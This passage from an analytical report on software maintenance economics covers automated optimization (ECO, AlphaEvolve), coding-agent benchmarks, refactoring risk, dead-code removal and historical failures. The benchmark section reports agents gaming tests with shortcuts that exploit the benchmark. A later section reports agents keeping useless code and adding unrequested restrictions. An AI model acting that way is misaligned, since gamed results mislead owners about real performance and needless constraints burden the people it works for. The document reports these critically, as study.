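ECO is Google's attempt to collect these small savings automatically. Its developers searched decades of changes to Google's code for ones that had made programs faster, and used them to compile a catalogue of common inefficiencies. One is building a long list without reserving space for it, which makes the computer keep moving the list to a bigger area of memory. ECO uses measurements to find the functions that take the most processor time, and looks among them for ones that resemble examples in the catalogue. A language model then rewrites those functions.

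Each rewrite must pass automatic tests, a review by the model itself, and a review by the people responsible for the code. After release, Google monitors the program's performance and can reverse the change. Lin and colleagues report that Google accepted over 6,400 of ECO's commits, which saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores. Google later rolled back fewer than 0.5% of them.

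Checks before release are much of the reason the rollback rate is low. Tests and human reviewers rejected 52% of the rewrites that removed unnecessary copying of data and 84% of those that removed repeated lookups in a table. Rewrites of the second kind often require understanding a larger stretch of code. Some of the rejected changes were fine. In one case, a reviewer replaced a correct change by ECO with a different one that greatly increased processor use, and Google had to undo it.

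The model costs little to run. Lin and colleagues estimate that generating 10,000 commits would cost about $3,000, or 30 cents each, at the prices of a recent Google model. They do not put a price on the reviewers' time but say the extra load was negligible.

Applying the decision rule to ECO requires some assumptions. If the total saving was 320,000 cores, the average commit saved 50. At an assumed $5 per core per month, that is $250 a month, or $6,000 over two years. Suppose the commit costs $200, nearly all of it for review, and p is 0.5%. The commit then pays for itself unless a regression would cost more than about $1.2 million. Google can probably keep L well below that for most programs, because it releases many changes gradually and reverses bad ones automatically. However, the rollback rate may understate p, because it excludes regressions that nobody noticed.

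ECO has also used up some of the easy opportunities. Lin and colleagues write that the remaining ones involve more complex restructuring, where the search more often flags code that looks inefficient but is unsafe to change. A growing share of the work may therefore have a higher p than the early commits did.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for a few large savings instead of thousands of small ones. A language model proposes many versions of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the model develops the best ones further. Google reported that one result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another result made a routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that routine must have taken about 5% of the training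 time, but training is so expensive that the change was still worth making. The announcement included no rollback rate to compare with ECO's.

### How well coding agents optimize programs

Coding agents, which read, edit and run code over many steps, can now find optimizations without a catalogue. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 32 working programs, mostly scientific applications from supercomputing competitions, and gave them up to eight hours to speed up each one. An agent's score was the average share of running time saved, counting zero for any program that failed a hidden check of its results. In November 2026, scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5, made programs about 3.8 times faster (geometric mean). That is far less than 60,000 times, but these were large programs in a field where people already care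 about speed.

The agents' results also illustrate why optimization is hard to do piece by piece. One change to a program for simulating quantum computers made it only 1.01 times as fast by itself, but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. A programmer who tested each change separately would probably have discarded this one. In another program, the same source code ran anywhere from 0.29 to 2.12 times as fast as the original, depending on the settings for building and running it.

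Other benchmarks compare agents with human programmers on well-known open-source projects. The tasks come from past changes that made a project faster, and the agent has to improve the older version. GSO has 102 such tasks from ten projects. The usual score, as *PerfAgent* (2026) describes it, is the agent's speedup divided by the human expert's. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, looked at ten agents' published results on 450 tasks from GSO and a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency. On 85% of the tasks, at least one agent matched or beat the human. This count is generous because no single agent did so well, but an owner could also run several agents and keep the fastest correct result.

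When Chen and colleagues reran the human improvements on four types of machine, only 39 of the 102 in GSO met that benchmark's standard for a real speedup every time. In a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 did, and the median change in running time was 0.03%. An owner who measures s on one machine may therefore find that it is smaller or absent on another.

Agents can also produce speedups that are not real. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) reports that some of the largest gains in its tests came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark, so it checks an agent's steps as well as its results. In *Accelerate Bench*, agents could test their work as often as they liked, but 40 of the 512 final results still counted as failures. A provider's safety system had stopped three of these runs. In the others, the agents' programs gave wrong results, ran out of time or memory, or failed in some other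 way.

That is a failure rate of about 7% before any human review. The hidden checks caught those failures because Liu and colleagues could specify exactly what each program had to compute. The owner of an old benefit system usually has no such specification. Coding agents can reduce C for that owner as much as for Google, but they reduce p only if somebody can tell whether the faster program still does the same job.

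## How often changes break working software

The chance p that a change breaks something can decide whether a clean-up is worthwhile. Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code*, cite a Microsoft survey in which 76% of developers said that refactoring carries a risk of bugs and regressions. Records from open-source projects suggest that about 2% of commits containing a refactoring cause a bug that later needs fixing, though this is a rough estimate. Bug fixes seem to go wrong more often, between about 4% and 24% of the time, depending on the program and on what counts as going wrong.

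### How a harmless-looking change alters behavior

In Java and similar languages, programmers group code into classes, and the functions in a class are called methods. A class can inherit methods from a parent class, and it can override an inherited method by defining its own version under the same name.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira, 2025) gives an example in which class B inherits from class A, and class C inherits from B. A programmer uses a standard command in Eclipse, a popular Java editor, to move the method m from B to C.

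| Class | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | k returns 10 | k returns 10 |
| B, child of A | k returns 20; m calls the parent's k | k returns 20 |
| C, child of B | no methods of its own | m calls the parent's k |

Suppose the program calls m on an object of class C. Before the move, C inherits m from B. That m calls the k of B's parent, A, and the result is 10. After the move, m calls the k of C's parent, B, and the result is 20. The code inside m is the same and the program still compiles, so the programmer gets no warning. Moving m back up from C to B would change the result from 20 to 10.

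Moving a method can also create an accidental override. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers*, by Brinksma, Wernsen and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which a programmer moves a method into a class called Target without knowing that Target has a child class, Sub, with a method of the same name. When the program calls the method on a Sub object, Sub's version runs instead of the moved one. The version of Eclipse they tried gave no warning of this either.

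Other refactorings break software by changing when code runs. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that read the first item of a list only if a certain condition held. IntelliJ IDEA, another editor, moved this code into a new method and made the item one of the method's inputs. Java works out a method's inputs before running the method, so the program now read the item without checking the condition, and it crashed because the list was empty. Even experienced IntelliJ developers could not understand the problem from the first bug report.

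Parts of a program may also share data. *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?* (Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues, 2012) describes a case in ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams. Its developers moved the settings for a figure's shadow from a general class to a more specific one. Shadows still appeared while users were drawing, but vanished when they saved, closed and reopened the diagram. Presumably the code that saved diagrams had not been updated to match the change.

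Finally, other code may rely on a method's side effect, which is something the method does besides returning a result. Brinksma and colleagues give the example of a method that also keeps an internal list sorted. A programmer might remove it because the parent class has a method of the same name that can take its place. If the parent's method does not sort the list, code that needs a sorted list may fail, and often nobody has documented that need.

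Even refactorings that experts have automated can break working software. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 reported bugs in the refactoring tools of Eclipse, IntelliJ and NetBeans. In 185 of them, the refactored program did not compile, which a programmer would notice at once. In the other 41, it compiled but behaved differently. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) describes an earlier test of 29 automated Java refactorings that found 63 bugs of this more dangerous kind. These counts don't show how often automated refactorings fail, because they leave out the ones that worked.

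AI models are good at spotting such mistakes in small programs. GPT-5.4 judged 93.8% of the 226 cases correctly, but the original programs were at most 28 lines long. Every case also contained a bug, so the score does not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm.

### How researchers trace a bug to a change

To estimate how often changes cause bugs, researchers have to work out which change caused each bug. Many use SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed in 2005. It starts from a commit that fixed a bug, finds the lines that the fix changed, and marks the earlier commit that last touched those lines as the probable cause.

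Suppose a programmer writes a faulty condition in January, a colleague moves it unchanged into a new method in March, and somebody corrects it in May. SZZ may pick the March commit as the source of the bug, because that commit was the last to touch the line before the fix. This makes refactoring look more dangerous than it is. Campos Neto, da Costa and Kulesza (2018) point out this flaw in *The Impact of Refactoring Changes on the SZZ Algorithm* and argue that SZZ should disregard refactorings. That may be sensible for other purposes, but it assumes that refactorings don't cause bugs, so researchers can't use it to study whether they do.

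SZZ also fails when a fix only adds lines, because there is no earlier line to look up. Linux is a good test of SZZ because its developers often name the faulty commit when they fix a bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) reports how SZZ and five variants performed on more than 76,000 such fixes. Only 40% to 60% of the commits they picked were right, and they found only 40% to 60% of the commits developers had named.

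Bug reports can be misleading too. Ferreira and colleagues read 1,477 reports from the projects they studied and judged that 65% did not describe bugs.

### Does refactoring cause bugs?

Bavota and colleagues applied SZZ to 63 releases of three Java programs: Ant, ArgoUML and Xerces. A tool found the refactorings between one release and the next, and two students checked them by hand, leaving 12,922 refactorings. About 15% of the refactored classes also had a change that led to a later bug fix. In most releases, refactored classes did not differ significantly from other classes in how likely they were to have such a change. In the dozen or so releases where they did differ, the refactored classes were always more likely to have one.

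Pull Up Method, a refactoring that moves a method from child classes to their parent, coincided with bugs in 40% of cases, but that was only 6 classes out of 15.

Because Bavota and colleagues compared whole releases, they could not tell whether a refactoring and a faulty change were in the same commit. If one programmer renamed a method in March and another broke a calculation in the same class in April, the class counted as a refactored class with a bug.

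Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020), in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, repeated the study with individual commits, on the same three programs and 100 others. They compared the odds that commits with and without a refactoring led to a later bug fix. In the 100 added programs, the odds were higher for commits with a refactoring, by a median factor of 2.13 if the refactoring and the fix only had to be in the same file, but 1.13 if they had to touch the same line. Commits with refactorings tend to be larger, and larger commits cause more bugs, but size did not explain the whole difference.

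The type of refactoring mattered more. With 1,571 cases instead of 15, the apparent danger of Pull Up Method almost disappeared, as its ratio was 1.03. Some other changes to class hierarchies still looked risky, such as splitting off a new child class, which had a ratio of 2.07. Renaming a method was safer than the average change, with a ratio of 0.54.

Di Penta and colleagues then read 384 cases in which a refactoring and a later bug fix had touched the same lines. They judged that the refactoring had caused the bug in only 147 of them, or 38%. In 68 of the others, the bug was older than the refactoring, as in the January example. In 74, the bug was in other lines of the same commit. In the remaining 95, the commits mixed so many changes that the cause was hard to identify, though the refactoring seemed unlikely to be it. Two people read each case, and they initially disagreed on 30% of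 them.

The 38% figure applies only to cases that SZZ had already singled out, although Ferreira and colleagues cite it as the share of refactorings that led to bug fixes. The share among all refactorings must be much lower.

Di Penta and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of p. Ant, ArgoUML and Xerces had 8,643 commits with refactorings, and SZZ linked 527 of them, or 6.1%, to a later fix of the same lines. If the refactoring was responsible in 38% of those, about 2.3% of commits with refactorings caused a bug. The true figure could be higher, because SZZ misses many bugs and a refactoring can break code in a different file. But p could be lower, because it covers only regressions that nobody detects before release, and developers may have caught some of these bugs earlier. The billing module's clean-up breaks even at a p of 2.8%, so the risk would be acceptable if the work took one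 such commit, but not if it took two.

Ferreira and colleagues studied 27,450 refactorings in 12 Java projects and reached a more favorable conclusion, that code with signs of poor design was less bug-prone if programmers had refactored it. Only 5.77% of single refactorings, those with no other refactoring in the same commit, were in code that later became buggy, compared with 1.75% of refactorings made in groups. The researchers also write that single refactorings "often" induced bugs, which seems too strong for 5.77%.

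Ferreira and colleagues' evidence that refactored code is less bug-prone is weak. In their analysis of single refactorings, about 26% of the buggy pieces of code had undergone refactoring and 74% had not. These figures mean little without knowing how much of all the code programmers had refactored. If they had refactored only 10%, refactored code was much more likely than other code to be buggy. The odds ratios below 1 that they also report would be better evidence, but the ratios, 0.29 for single refactorings and 0.69 for grouped ones, make single refactorings look safer than grouped ones, while the percentages make them look riskier.

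It is also unclear how many of these bugs the refactorings caused. Where single refactorings preceded a bug report, a median of 19 changes came in between, and any of those could have caused the bug. One project, Elasticsearch, accounted for 65% of the single refactorings in code that became buggy, so the average may not represent the other 11 projects well.

Some of the cases are convincing, however. Developers of Spring Boot, a toolkit for building Java applications, moved several lines of code into a new method while adding a feature. They did not pass the user's command-line arguments to the new method. As a result, a configuration file no longer loaded for at least one user, who reported the problem four months after the change.

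The three studies have compatible results because they compare different things. Programmers often refactor code they are already changing for other reasons, and code that changes a lot tends to have more bugs. Refactored classes can therefore look worse in a comparison of releases even if the refactoring did little harm. Refactoring does sometimes cause a bug in an individual commit, and this risk is small but fairly well established. Clearer code may still lead to fewer mistakes over the following years, so refactoring could help on balance, but this benefit is less certain.

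### How often fixes go wrong

Owners can put off refactoring, but they usually have to fix serious bugs, and fixes carry risks too. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Among common bug types, developers most often made mistakes when fixing concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. They got 39% of those fixes wrong.

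Unfamiliarity with the code may be part of the reason. Developers who had never touched the files involved made 27% of the incorrect fixes, but it is hard to tell whether this matters without knowing what share of the correct fixes they made.

Some incorrect fixes only fail to remove the original bug, so estimates of how often fixes introduce new defects are lower than estimates of how often fixes are incorrect. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes the software researcher Capers Jones, who estimated that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and over 20% do in very complex and poorly structured programs.

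*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that 60 of 1,542 commits fixing regressions, or about 4%, caused another regression. This is a minimum because it leaves out regressions that nobody reported or whose cause the researchers could not identify.

In one of their cases, a change to how Linux handled memory for certain Intel graphics chips caused crashes. Developers fixed the crashes, but the fix made Linux misjudge the amount of memory on another chip. The fix for that caused a third bug. Daniel Vetter, the main developer of the graphics driver, wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Resolving all three bugs took 290 days from the first report. Linux runs on so many kinds of hardware that developers can hardly test every fix on all of them.

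### What the rates add up to

Even a small p adds up over many changes. If each change has a chance p of causing a regression, it has a chance 1 − p of causing none, and the chance that n changes all cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one regression is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| p | 10 changes | 100 changes | 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
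| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A programmer who wants to make 100 changes with at most a 10% chance of any regression needs to keep the risk of each change to about 0.1%, far below the rough estimate for refactorings.

The formula assumes that changes fail independently. This is probably not quite true, because a programmer who misunderstands a module may get several changes to it wrong. Suppose 100 changes come in ten batches of ten, each batch has a 1% chance of failing, and all the changes in a batch succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one regression is then 10% instead of 63%, but each failure brings ten regressions. The average number of regressions is n·p, or one, in both cases, so an owner can use it to weigh expected costs without assuming independence.

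Faulty repairs add to the work. Suppose each repair adds r new defects on average. One defect then needs one repair, which creates r more defects. Those need r repairs, which create r² defects, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total number of repairs is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

An incorrect fix that leaves the original bug in place can also count toward r, since somebody has to repair that bug again.

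| Case | r | Repairs per original defect |
|---|---|---|
| Regression fixes in Linux (minimum) | 4% | 1.04 |
| Jones's general estimate | 7% | 1.08 |
| Operating-system fixes, upper figure | 24.4% | 1.32 |
| Concurrency fixes | 39% | 1.64 |
| Hypothetical | 50% | 2 |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 10 |

When r is 50%, faulty repairs double the work. At 100%, each repair creates as much work as it removes, so the repairs never end. None of the measured rates comes close to that, so endless repair is probably not the usual reason why old systems stay slow and redundant. But an average for a whole program can hide a module where r is much higher. Researchers may also have missed the worst programs, because owners are likely to abandon a program they cannot repair.

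If 2% of changes (p) and 20% of repairs (r) cause a regression, a team that makes 1,000 changes a year should expect about 20 regressions from the changes and 5 more from the repairs. If each costs $1,000 to fix, the total is $25,000 a year, and the team can reasonably keep improving its program. In a large benefit system, each might cost $1 million. The total would then be $25 million a year, and the owner would have good reason to forbid any change that isn't strictly necessary.

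## Removing code that nobody understands

An owner who forbids unnecessary changes still has to decide what to do with code that seems to have no use. Deleting it makes the program smaller and easier to read, but a programmer who doesn't know what the code is for cannot judge the risk. Many programmers follow Chesterton's fence, the rule that you should not remove something until you know why somebody put it there.

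The rule comes from *The Thing* (1929), a book of essays by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. Two reformers find a fence across a road. One sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. The other tells the first to go away and think, and says "I may allow you to destroy it" once the first can explain what the fence is for.

Chesterton accepted that somebody who knows a fence's purpose can have good reason to remove it, if they conclude that the purpose was always bad, that it has become bad, or that the fence no longer serves it. But he assumed that nobody builds a fence by accident. This is less true of programs, where people copy code they don't need and leave behind pieces of abandoned plans. He also doesn't say what to do when everyone who knew the purpose has left.

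### How reasons get lost

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it takes the form it does, and can see how a new demand fits into the existing design. Naur thought that documents could never fully convey this theory.

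His main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. One group wrote it, and a second group that set out to extend it had the full code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first group. The second group still proposed several major additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in the notes. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

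In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone. If he is right, nobody could ever meet Chesterton's condition for a dead program, so its owner could never remove anything from it.

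Naur's evidence does not support so strong a claim. He described two cases, which he had seen or heard about from people involved. The compiler case shows that capable programmers can misuse good documents, but it does not show that documents can never be good enough. Naur softened the claim a few lines later, when he called such a revival "at best costly". Programmers can also learn about old code by running it and watching what it does. But Naur was probably right that much of the reasoning behind a program never gets written down, and that an owner who replaces a whole team at once will lose it.

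### Behavior that users come to rely on

Even a complete record of why code was written would not be enough to show that removing it is safe, because users find uses for a program that its developers never intended. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. The law concerns APIs, the sets of requests that programs can make of one another. With enough users, somebody will depend on each observable behavior of an API, whatever its documentation promises.

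tom1299 (2022), in *Hyrum's Law*, repeats an example from a book on software engineering at Google. Some programs store items in a hash-based set, which makes them quick to look up but guarantees no particular order. If the program always happens to return the items in the same order, users may start to assume that order. Suppose one of them writes a program that treats the first item as the newest. A programmer who later switches to a faster kind of set will change the order and break that user's program. Studying the original design would not have prevented this, because nobody ever had a reason for the order.

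So a programmer needs to know who relies on a piece of code now, as well as why somebody wrote it. The law is an exaggeration if taken literally, and it matters much less for a routine that only two other modules use, since a programmer can check both. Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users of widely used software complain quickly when something breaks. Their complaints make regressions easier to find, but can also force developers to preserve behavior they never wanted.

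### A failure from deleting code

Debian, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, includes its own copy of OpenSSL, a collection of encryption code that many programs use. In April 2006 a user reported that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory mistakes, gave warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator. The generator was reading memory before the program had set its contents, which is usually a bug. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) reports that Kurt Roeckx of Debian traced the warnings to two lines and asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing them, admitting, "I have no idea what effect this really has". Few people replied. One of them, who used an OpenSSL address, wrote, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them."

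Hudson (2008) explained in *The actual change* that the two identical lines did different jobs. OpenSSL keeps a pool of unpredictable data from which it makes random numbers. One line, in the function that returns those numbers, mixed whatever was in the caller's memory into the pool. This added at most a little unpredictability, and OpenSSL already had a setting that left the line out. The other line was in the function that adds unpredictable data to the pool, and without that line almost nothing reached the pool.

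Debian removed both. The encryption keys that OpenSSL then generated were easy to guess. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, inferred from Debian's tool for detecting bad keys that the pool held only about 18 bits of unpredictability. That gives about 262,000 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The faulty version appeared on September 17, 2006, and Debian warned its users on May 13, 2008, according to Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. Computers that had never run Debian were also at risk if their users had copied weak keys to them.

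Roeckx asked before removing anything, but he got permission rather than an explanation, so he still failed Chesterton's test of knowing what a thing is for before removing it. Some of the blame belongs to OpenSSL's developers, who had not documented in the code why it read uninitialized memory. The mistake was also hard to see. Hudson missed it on first reading because programmers usually review a change as a short list of altered lines, without the code around them.

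Debian also had not fully understood how it built the package. Its first attempt at the change had no effect because somebody had put the edited file in the wrong place (Kinkhorst, 2008, *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1*).

### Failures from leaving code in place

Dead code is code that no longer runs or whose results nobody uses. In 2012 some of it nearly ruined Knight Capital, a large American stock broker. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the function involved, called Power Peg. It split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power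 Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. On August 1, orders with the flag set to "yes" reached that server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, on which Knight lost over $460 million.

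Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's failure happened during an attempt to delete Power Peg, although people usually tell the story as a warning about keeping dead code. Knight would have avoided the loss by deleting Power Peg in 2003, and probably also by leaving it alone and giving the new code its own flag. An owner who uses the decision rule for clean-up should therefore count the danger of keeping dead code as part of the saving s from removing it, and the danger of removing it incompletely as part of p.

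The Ariane 5 rocket carried a better example of code that engineers should have removed. On its first flight, in June 1996, it lost its guidance data about 37 seconds after engine ignition, veered off course and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software from the older Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the guidance unit before launch, and its results were meaningless after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let engineers resume a late, interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989.

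Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. It also picked up horizontal speed five times faster. The alignment function computed a value related to that speed and tried to store it as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the guidance unit's error message as flight data and swiveled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

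The principle of Chesterton's fence would have allowed engineers to remove this function, because the Board could explain exactly why it had once existed and why that reason no longer applied. The Board was less sure why engineers had kept it. The official reason was "commonality", and the Board presumed they had thought it unwise to make unnecessary changes to software that had worked well on the older rocket. That view is often sensible, since changes frequently cause regressions. But this software was going into a different rocket, where even unchanged code could behave differently.

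The leftover function was one of several causes. Nobody had tested the guidance unit with Ariane 5's flight path. Engineers had also found seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. This effort to save computing time also contributed to the failure. The Board's first recommendation was still that no software function should run during flight unless the rocket needs it.

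### How much code is dead

Some of the best evidence comes from companies that delete dead code automatically. Norman (2023) reported that Google's tool, Sensenmann, had deleted nearly 5% of all the company's C++ code. The dead share must have been higher, since the tool deletes only code that it can identify as dead and that engineers agree to remove.

Meta has a similar tool, SCARF. According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines in five years through over 370,000 separate requests, or about 270 lines each. It analyzes hundreds of millions of lines, so the deleted code equals at least a tenth of the code it now checks. However, some of the deleted code belonged to products Meta had decided to close, such as a photo-sharing app called Moments, so the total does not show how much code had fallen out of use unnoticed.

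These companies are rich and have unusually good tools. Most other organizations probably remove a smaller share of their dead code, and *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) found little earlier evidence of anyone removing it on an industrial scale.

Dead code also takes up programmers' time. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) describes a case study of a company's web application in which 48% of changes to dead methods were unnecessary, for instance because programmers later deleted the methods. It also cites evidence that dead code makes a program harder to understand, and harder to maintain for programmers who don't know the program. Dead code may therefore be part of the reason nobody understands some of the code around it.

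It is less clear how often apparently dead code turns out to be useful. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how long pieces of code last, and only one distinguished dead methods that programmers had removed from those that had come back into use.

### How automated deletion works

Google's tool starts from a map of which programs use which libraries (collections of shared code) and proposes deleting any library that no program uses. This check misses libraries used only by programs that nobody runs, so Google also records each time somebody runs one of its internal programs. If nobody has run a program for a long time, the tool proposes deleting it together with any libraries that only it uses.

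Google's testing system regularly runs a library's tests even if no real program uses the library. If those runs counted as use, the deletion tool could remove only untested code. It therefore ignores test runs and tries to delete a library and its tests together.

Meta's tool, SCARF, also combines a map of the code with records of use. Suppose a table in a program links the web address "/photos/" to the code that displays photos. The code alone does not show whether anybody visits that address, but the server's records do. If nobody visits it, SCARF can delete the entry and any code that only that entry used. An earlier version of SCARF checked each piece of code separately, so two dead modules that used each other both appeared to be in use. Checking the whole map at once increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

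Both tools use other safeguards besides their maps. Google keeps a list of exceptions, such as programs that exist only as examples or that run where it cannot record them. Before deleting anything, SCARF searches for the code's name as plain text, in case another program refers to it in a way the map doesn't cover. This leaves some dead code in place, but Meta considers that less serious than deleting live code.

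Engineers review most of the deletions, although Meta skips review in languages where it trusts the analysis. Meta acknowledges that some wrong deletions have reached its live products, usually because the tool did not recognize how the code was being used, and says that other safeguards exist to catch them. Neither company gives a rate of wrong deletions. Norman reports an estimate that automatic deletion has paid for itself tens of times over at Google. The estimate comes from a supporter of the project, but even a much smaller return would justify it.

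### Does the rule protect bad code?

Critics can fairly call Chesterton's fence a form of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, because it puts the whole burden of proof on the person who wants to remove something. This gives the most protection to the worst-documented code, since a confusing module that its author never explained takes hours longer to investigate before deletion than a documented one.

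Code that isn't removed can also spread. According to Google's *Large-Scale Changes*, the company's engineers often use existing code as an example when they write new code, so an outdated method may gain users even while Google is trying to retire it.

Coding agents may be making the problem worse. In *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, the blogger subjunct complains that agents assume any code they find is there for a reason. An agent asked to replace a day-old feature may add code to keep the old version working too. Agents start most sessions with no memory of earlier ones, so they rarely know why any code is there and preserve all of it. The next agent must then work around each new restriction as well. subjunct thinks large organizations have always had this problem, but that agents create it faster than people ever could.

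This is one programmer's impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, because an agent that keeps useless code usually still passes its tests, while deleting something important is a plain failure. The problem seems partly fixable, since a programmer can tell an agent which code is safe to discard or have it record its reasons as it works.

The criticism is strongest where mistakes do little harm. If a programmer can restore a deleted report within minutes, it makes little sense to spend two days finding out why somebody created it. Where a mistake could cost millions or go unnoticed for years, a bias toward the status quo is reasonable. Even then, Chesterton's rule requires somebody to look for the reason, so an owner who cites it to leave code alone without ever investigating is misapplying it.

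### Switching code off and watching

When nobody can find out why a piece of code exists, its owner can often switch it off reversibly and see what happens. Feathers's *Strategic Code Deletion* suggests an even gentler first step, adding a probe that records each time the suspect code runs. If the probe records nothing for long enough, a programmer can disable the code, wait again and then delete it.

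Meta does something similar with whole products. Its paper *Automating product deprecation* (2023) describes how the company warns users, gives them time to download their data, disables the product, and only later deletes the code and data. Signs of use normally block automatic deletion, but engineers can override the block. If a disabled product still gets one request a day, somebody has to decide whether that request matters. Data needs more caution than code, because programmers usually keep old versions of code but may be unable to recover deleted data.

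How long to watch depends on how rarely the code runs. A year-end routine runs every December, so a full year is enough. Code for emergencies is harder. If it runs at random, once every T years on average, the chance of seeing no use in w years of watching is

e^(−w/T)

where e is about 2.718.

| Average use | No use seen in 3 months | In 1 year | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
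| Once a year | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| Once in ten years | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Engineers used Ariane 4's countdown feature only once in roughly a decade. Anyone monitoring its use for three years would probably have concluded that it was dead code, although it was still useful on that rocket. When code is used this rarely, its owner has to find out what it is for.

Switching code off is also only a temporary measure. Power Peg was switched off for nine years but was still dangerous because Knight never deleted it. The switches also accumulate. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has tens of thousands of them in its software and adds at least a thousand a month. It estimates that removing the stale ones by hand would take thousands of hours. A programmer who switches something off should therefore set a date for deleting it. Testing beforehand that the change can be undone safely is also worthwhile,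 since Knight's attempt to undo its change started Power Peg on seven more servers.

Switching off code and watching for problems works only if somebody would notice the failure. Debian in effect did this with a line of code for 20 months, and people used the resulting weak keys without trouble, because a predictable key works as well as an unpredictable one until an attacker guesses it. Before removing code for encryption, backups or safety checks, a programmer has to understand it or deliberately test whether it still protects anything.

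## What tests and proofs can guarantee about a change

Programmers can make mistakes even in code they understand, so large software companies put each change through several checks. Suppose a company charges customers a late fee of 0.05% of their balance per day. The old routine calculates each day's fee, rounds it to the nearest cent and adds up the daily fees. It also suspends the fee after the government declares a natural disaster, which it last did two years ago.

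A programmer writes a faster routine that multiplies the daily fee by the number of days and rounds once at the end. The new routine returns the fee in dollars instead of cents, and the programmer has forgotten the disaster rule.

### From the programmer's desk to the customers

The programmer starts with local tests, which check the changed routine by itself. One test checks that a customer who owes $100 for 10 days pays $0.50, and the new routine passes. Local tests catch simple slips, such as a wrong percentage, within seconds, but they are worse at catching cases the programmer forgot. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who does not think to test an unusual case probably did not consider it when writing the code either.

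The company then runs its regression tests, which cover the rest of the program and include tests that programmers added after earlier bugs. A test of the accounting module fails because that module requires amounts in cents, and the programmer corrects the units. Regression tests are good at catching this kind of damage to other modules, but only where somebody has written a test for the behavior, and nobody has written one for the rounding or the disaster rule.

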